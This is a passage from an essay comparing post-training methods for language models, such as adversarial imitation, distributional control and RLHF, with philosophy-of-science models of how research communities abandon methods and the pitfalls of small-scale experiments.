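PARED alone did worse than copying in the main Qwen experiment but better with 500 examples or general instructions. Copying followed by PARED did better than copying alone in every column. These results support using a learned reward in addition to copying more than using one instead of copying.

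The copying baseline, however, received neither the extra training nor the judgments of the 27-billion-parameter model, though Wiliński and colleagues did choose its checkpoint by validation loss. Those judgments may account for much of PARED's benefit. Without prior copying, training Qwen directly on the judge's scores reached 72.4%, almost the same as PARED. After copying, PARED did much better than training on the judge's scores for Qwen and much worse for Gemma, so it is unclear how much the discriminator adds. DPO after copying is also a useful control because it gives the copied model more training on the same demonstrations. It reached 82.0% on Qwen, compared with 85.8% for PARED, and the confidence intervals overlap.

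The discriminator's scores also illustrate the difference between recognizing demonstrations and judging quality. Given a random demonstration and a random model answer, it scored the demonstration higher 83% of the time for adult users and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 answers from one model, its choice beat a random alternative only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

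An experiment with a frozen discriminator shows why updating it matters. The discriminator had learned to favour length, so the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during training, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The policy's success rate against the original model was only 58.1%. With regular updates, answers stayed near 650 tokens. Removing length from the frozen discriminator's features worked almost as well, raising the success rate to 83.7%. The developer could find the bias towards length by reading the discriminator's coefficients, which would be much harder with a large neural network.

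### What had changed since 2018

Adversarial training started from far better models. A discriminator can easily reject a weak generator's clumsy sentences without providing much information about how to improve them. Modern pretrained models already write fluently, so the remaining differences are more likely to be in content. But GAIL was still unstable on PaLM 2, so better starting models cannot be the whole explanation.

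Cai and colleagues tested which parts of RARO mattered by removing them one at a time and measuring the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Copying the demonstrations scored 35.7% on the same test.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No option to declare a tie | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
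| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No memory of earlier policy answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the order is uncertain, but none of the last three versions was clearly better than copying. Without reasoning, the critic labeled every pair a tie, and the policy stopped learning. Without a memory of earlier answers, the critic forgot old tricks and the policy cycled through them. Researchers in 2018 could have stored old answers or compared answers in pairs, but they had no language models that could reason about a mathematical solution.

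Some of the old instability remains. RARO's rewards rose and fell during poetry training, though they generally trended upward. Its largest model had 7 billion parameters. Of the revived methods, IQLearn depends least on recent models, since it trains on fixed demonstrations and uses nearly the same amount of compute as copying. Its gains are smaller, however, and the original IQLearn algorithm appeared only after the language GAN papers.

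## Whether dropping the methods was reasonable on the evidence of the time

Most of the results favouring the neglected methods appeared after developers had settled on RLHF. In 2022 developers had only a few small experiments to judge by, and a few experiments can make the better of two methods look worse even when everyone reads the results correctly.

### How the better method can lose

Suppose a new method succeeds on 60% of tasks and the known one on 50%. A group that tries the new method on five tasks will see two or fewer successes about 32% of the time, and will sensibly conclude that it is worse. If five groups run five trials each and pool their 25 results, they will see a success rate below 50% about 15% of the time, and all of them will give up. If each group looks only at its own results, all five will give up only about 0.3% of the time.

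Having each group judge separately has drawbacks. On average, 1.6 of the five groups will abandon the better method. If the new method's true success rate were 40%, at least one group would stay with it 85% of the time, compared with 15% if they pooled their results.

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this trade-off with simulated researchers. Each researcher's belief about a method works like a record of α successes and β failures. The estimated success rate is α/(α + β), and after s successes in n new trials it becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). In every round, each researcher uses the method they rate higher, then updates on their own results and those of their contacts.

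Researchers learn how well a method works only by using it. A researcher who has seen the new method succeed two times in five estimates its success rate at 40%. As long as the known method keeps succeeding half the time, this researcher never goes back to the new one and so never corrects the mistaken estimate.

Groups in which everyone saw all the results settled on a method sooner but were wrong more often, because one unlucky run of results could mislead everyone at once. Groups with fewer connections kept both methods in use longer. Stubborn starting beliefs also helped, but very stubborn researchers with few connections often failed to agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends.

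### How far the result extends

Zollman's two methods differed in success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials per round, the advantage of sparse communication fell below two percentage points when the methods differed by one point, and vanished when they differed by 2.5. Larger communities also gained little from sparse communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original difference, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.1% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the sparse group always chose correctly but took 1,977.

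Limiting communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, small batches of data and small differences between methods. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better, such as having researchers keep exploring or agree on how much evidence is enough. In the example above, waiting for 100 pooled trials would cut the chance of wrongly rejecting the new method to about 2%, without anyone ignoring data. They accept the broader point about transient diversity, which held in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* likewise argues that many mechanisms that improve group decisions work by prolonging diversity.

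Zollman's main historical example is also in doubt. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. On the usual account, this study persuaded researchers to drop the correct theory that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before it and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. A method can lack supporters long before anyone publishes evidence against it, and distributional control was in much the same position.

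### Dividing the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considered a community that already agrees on which method is more promising. In one version of the model, the chance that n groups solve a problem with a given method is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k is how quickly effort pays off. For simplicity, Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods can work.

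Suppose there are ten groups, k is 0.2, and p is 0.6 for the first method and 0.3 for the second. If all ten use the first method, the community succeeds 52% of the time. If three switch to the second, it succeeds 59% of the time, the highest rate for any split. The tenth group to join the first method adds only 1.8 percentage points, while the first group to try the second adds 5.4.

This can be true even if no group thinks the second method is better. Kitcher distinguishes what researchers should believe from what they should work on, and argues that scientists who each choose rationally can still, as a community, divide their effort poorly. By the same reasoning, each developer in 2022 could have been right to choose RLHF while the field put too little work into the alternatives.

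Ambition can partly correct the imbalance. If everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance at a prize, each group has a 5.2% chance of winning when all ten use the first method. A group that switches alone has a 5.4% chance, so one group switches. A second group would lower its own chance by switching, so nine stay with the first method, and the community has a 56% chance of success. But if a method needs several groups to produce any results, no group gains by switching alone. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once. Naver Labs Europe played something like this role for distributional control.

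### Which assumptions fit machine learning

The trap in Zollman's model fits machine learning well because researchers learn about a training method mainly by using it, and Pan's survey suggests that maintainers of training software never examine most new methods. The conditions that Rosenstock and colleagues identify also fit distributional control better than they might seem to. Few researchers ever tried DPG, and the relevant trial for a training method is a training run. Most papers report few of those, even though a benchmark may contain thousands of problems.

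Zollman assumes that each method has a fixed success rate, but DPG improved when its developers added a baseline. Kitcher's model is closer to the truth because success in it depends on how many people work on a method. But his assumption that only one method can work does not fit, because a laboratory can combine methods or use them for different purposes.

The trials may also not be independent, and the 0.3% in the example holds only if they are. If five groups use the same software and it contains a fault that ruins the new method, all five will reject it. Shared number formats, datasets and default settings also make the trials less independent.

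Both models also depend on researchers agreeing about what counts as success. The participants in the 2022 forum exchange disagreed about what a language model is for, and more trials would not have settled that disagreement.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Even a well-run experiment on a small model may give the wrong answer about a large one. The most extensive test for reinforcement learning comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, they measured the average share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held out from training. They then fitted a curve to the results:

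R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the model's accuracy before training, C is the computation used so far, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

The curve shows how a ranking can reverse. Suppose two methods start from zero with B = 1. The first method has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half of it after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it after 2,000. After 1,000 hours, the first leads by 25% to 20%. They are tied at 4,000 hours, and by 16,000 the second leads by 53% to 47%.

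Khatri and colleagues first tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into one recipe, then reversed each choice in turn in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They ran the final recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours. Small batches and shorter answers did better early on, but larger batches and longer answers later overtook them, so comparing methods only at a single small budget would have led them to choose the wrong settings.

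But a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run closely predicted the rest. Most of the 16,000-hour variants also reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. Three repetitions of the same recipe gave a margin of error of about two percentage points on the ceiling, so smaller differences mean little.

How much a component helped also depended on the rest of the recipe. Using a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early recipe, but made little difference in the final one. This change reduces the kind of rounding mismatch that Qi and colleagues studied.

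These experiments varied the details of reward maximization and measured average accuracy. They show that early rankings can be wrong, but not that distributional control would have overtaken RLHF with more computation.

### Size or poor tuning

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a reversal that looks even larger. Among five methods that train on fixed data, SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, came last at 1.5 billion parameters with 38.7% and first at 7 billion with 85.8%. But answer format accounts for much of its lead at the larger size. Under a more flexible rule for extracting answers, SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning shrinks from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

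The comparison also used the same β, 0.1, for SimPO, DPO and two other methods instead of tuning it for each. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, so for a 100-token answer this setting multiplies SimPO's log-probabilities by 0.001 and DPO's log-ratios by 0.1. The shared β therefore didn't tune the methods equally well, which may partly explain SimPO's poor result on small models.

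*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor tuning is the main reason small experiments mislead. The researchers pretrained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many randomly chosen settings. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they could not find a reliable relationship between size and performance. The relationship was visible but imprecise with 64 settings, and accurate with 256.

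Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came close to the best possible result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include a good setting 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. The smaller model would need 16 tries to reach 73%.

As a test, Lourie and colleagues revisited whether a transformer should normalize its internal signals before or after each layer's main computation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Small, thoroughly tuned experiments favoured normalizing before, the modern choice. But one way of extending the curves suggested that normalizing after would eventually perform better at sizes they had not tested, so even good tuning did not make predictions far beyond the tested sizes reliable.

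Research on optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes, shows that a method's measured advantage can depend on tuning and model size. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. Wen and Hall (2025) compared ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. With careful tuning, the fastest group was 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

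In some areas, rankings from small models do hold at larger sizes. *DataDecide* (2025) reports that, for choosing pretraining data, ranking the candidates at one small size works about as well as fitting curves across several sizes, which implies that few rankings reverse. But *Signal and Noise* (2025) points to benchmarks on which only models trained with a lot of compute do better than chance, so small models' scores cannot be used to rank candidates there. Nobody had done comparable work on distributional control by 2022, so developers did not know which pattern it would follow.

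### What a fair comparison needs

These findings imply four requirements for a comparison that could justify dropping a method.

- Each method needs an equally thorough search for good settings. Giving every method the same settings, or relying on published defaults, is not enough.
- Each method needs the same total computation, including any spent on collecting data, estimating Z or sampling several answers. If one method improves faster and another reaches a higher ceiling, a single budget can favour either, so the researchers should compare several.
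- At least one measure must be able to register the benefit the method claims to offer, such as the share of women in a set of biographies.
- The comparison needs more than one scale. Lourie and colleagues used three sizes in their test, two to fit the curve and one to check its prediction.

Repeated runs matter for all four. In the comparison of post-training algorithms, one DPO variant beat the original by 4.1 points on average over five runs, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the 19 variants tested.

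No published comparison between distributional control and RLHF met these requirements by 2022. The 2020 experiments measured diversity, but they used one small model and gave the methods unequal numbers of samples. The 2022 experiments mainly tested an improvement to DPG. This evidence was too limited to show that distributional control did not work, but it was reasonable for developers to keep using RLHF, since raters already liked its outputs and there was too little evidence to recommend switching.

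Researchers had better grounds for dropping language GANs than for dropping IRL on large language models. Caccia and colleagues tuned the GANs more heavily than the method that beat them and measured both quality and diversity, though only on short texts. No comparable test of IRL on large language models existed before RLHF became standard.

### The cost of keeping a method alive

Initial tests can take little compute compared with the training runs they inform. Each of Khatri and colleagues' 4,000-GPU-hour tests used 4% as much compute as their longest run. If one neglected method in ten turned out to be useful, finding it would take about 40,000 GPU-hours on average, so it would have to save at least that much or offer something of equal value. A laboratory that trains many models could recover those hours over several of them. Tests on smaller models take even less compute, since Lourie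 and colleagues estimate that pretraining one model with a billion parameters takes as much as pretraining 1,024 models with 34 million.

Researchers' time is harder to spare. In the example based on Kitcher's model, moving three of the ten groups lowers the chance of success with the favoured method from 52% to 45%. The community gains overall, but the groups that move are more likely to produce no useful result. A company competing to release a better assistant has little reason to accept that risk when its rivals would share the benefit. This is an argument for public funding or for laboratories with longer horizons, but only a weak criticism of any one developer.

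Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that the necessary forces were impossible. The group around Naver Labs Europe did the same for DPG on a smaller scale, and some of its members were still working on the method in 2025, when they published α-DPG. The field therefore kept a minority line of work going with only a small team, but small teams make slow progress. Two years passed between the first GDC experiments and the baseline, which a larger group might well have tried sooner.
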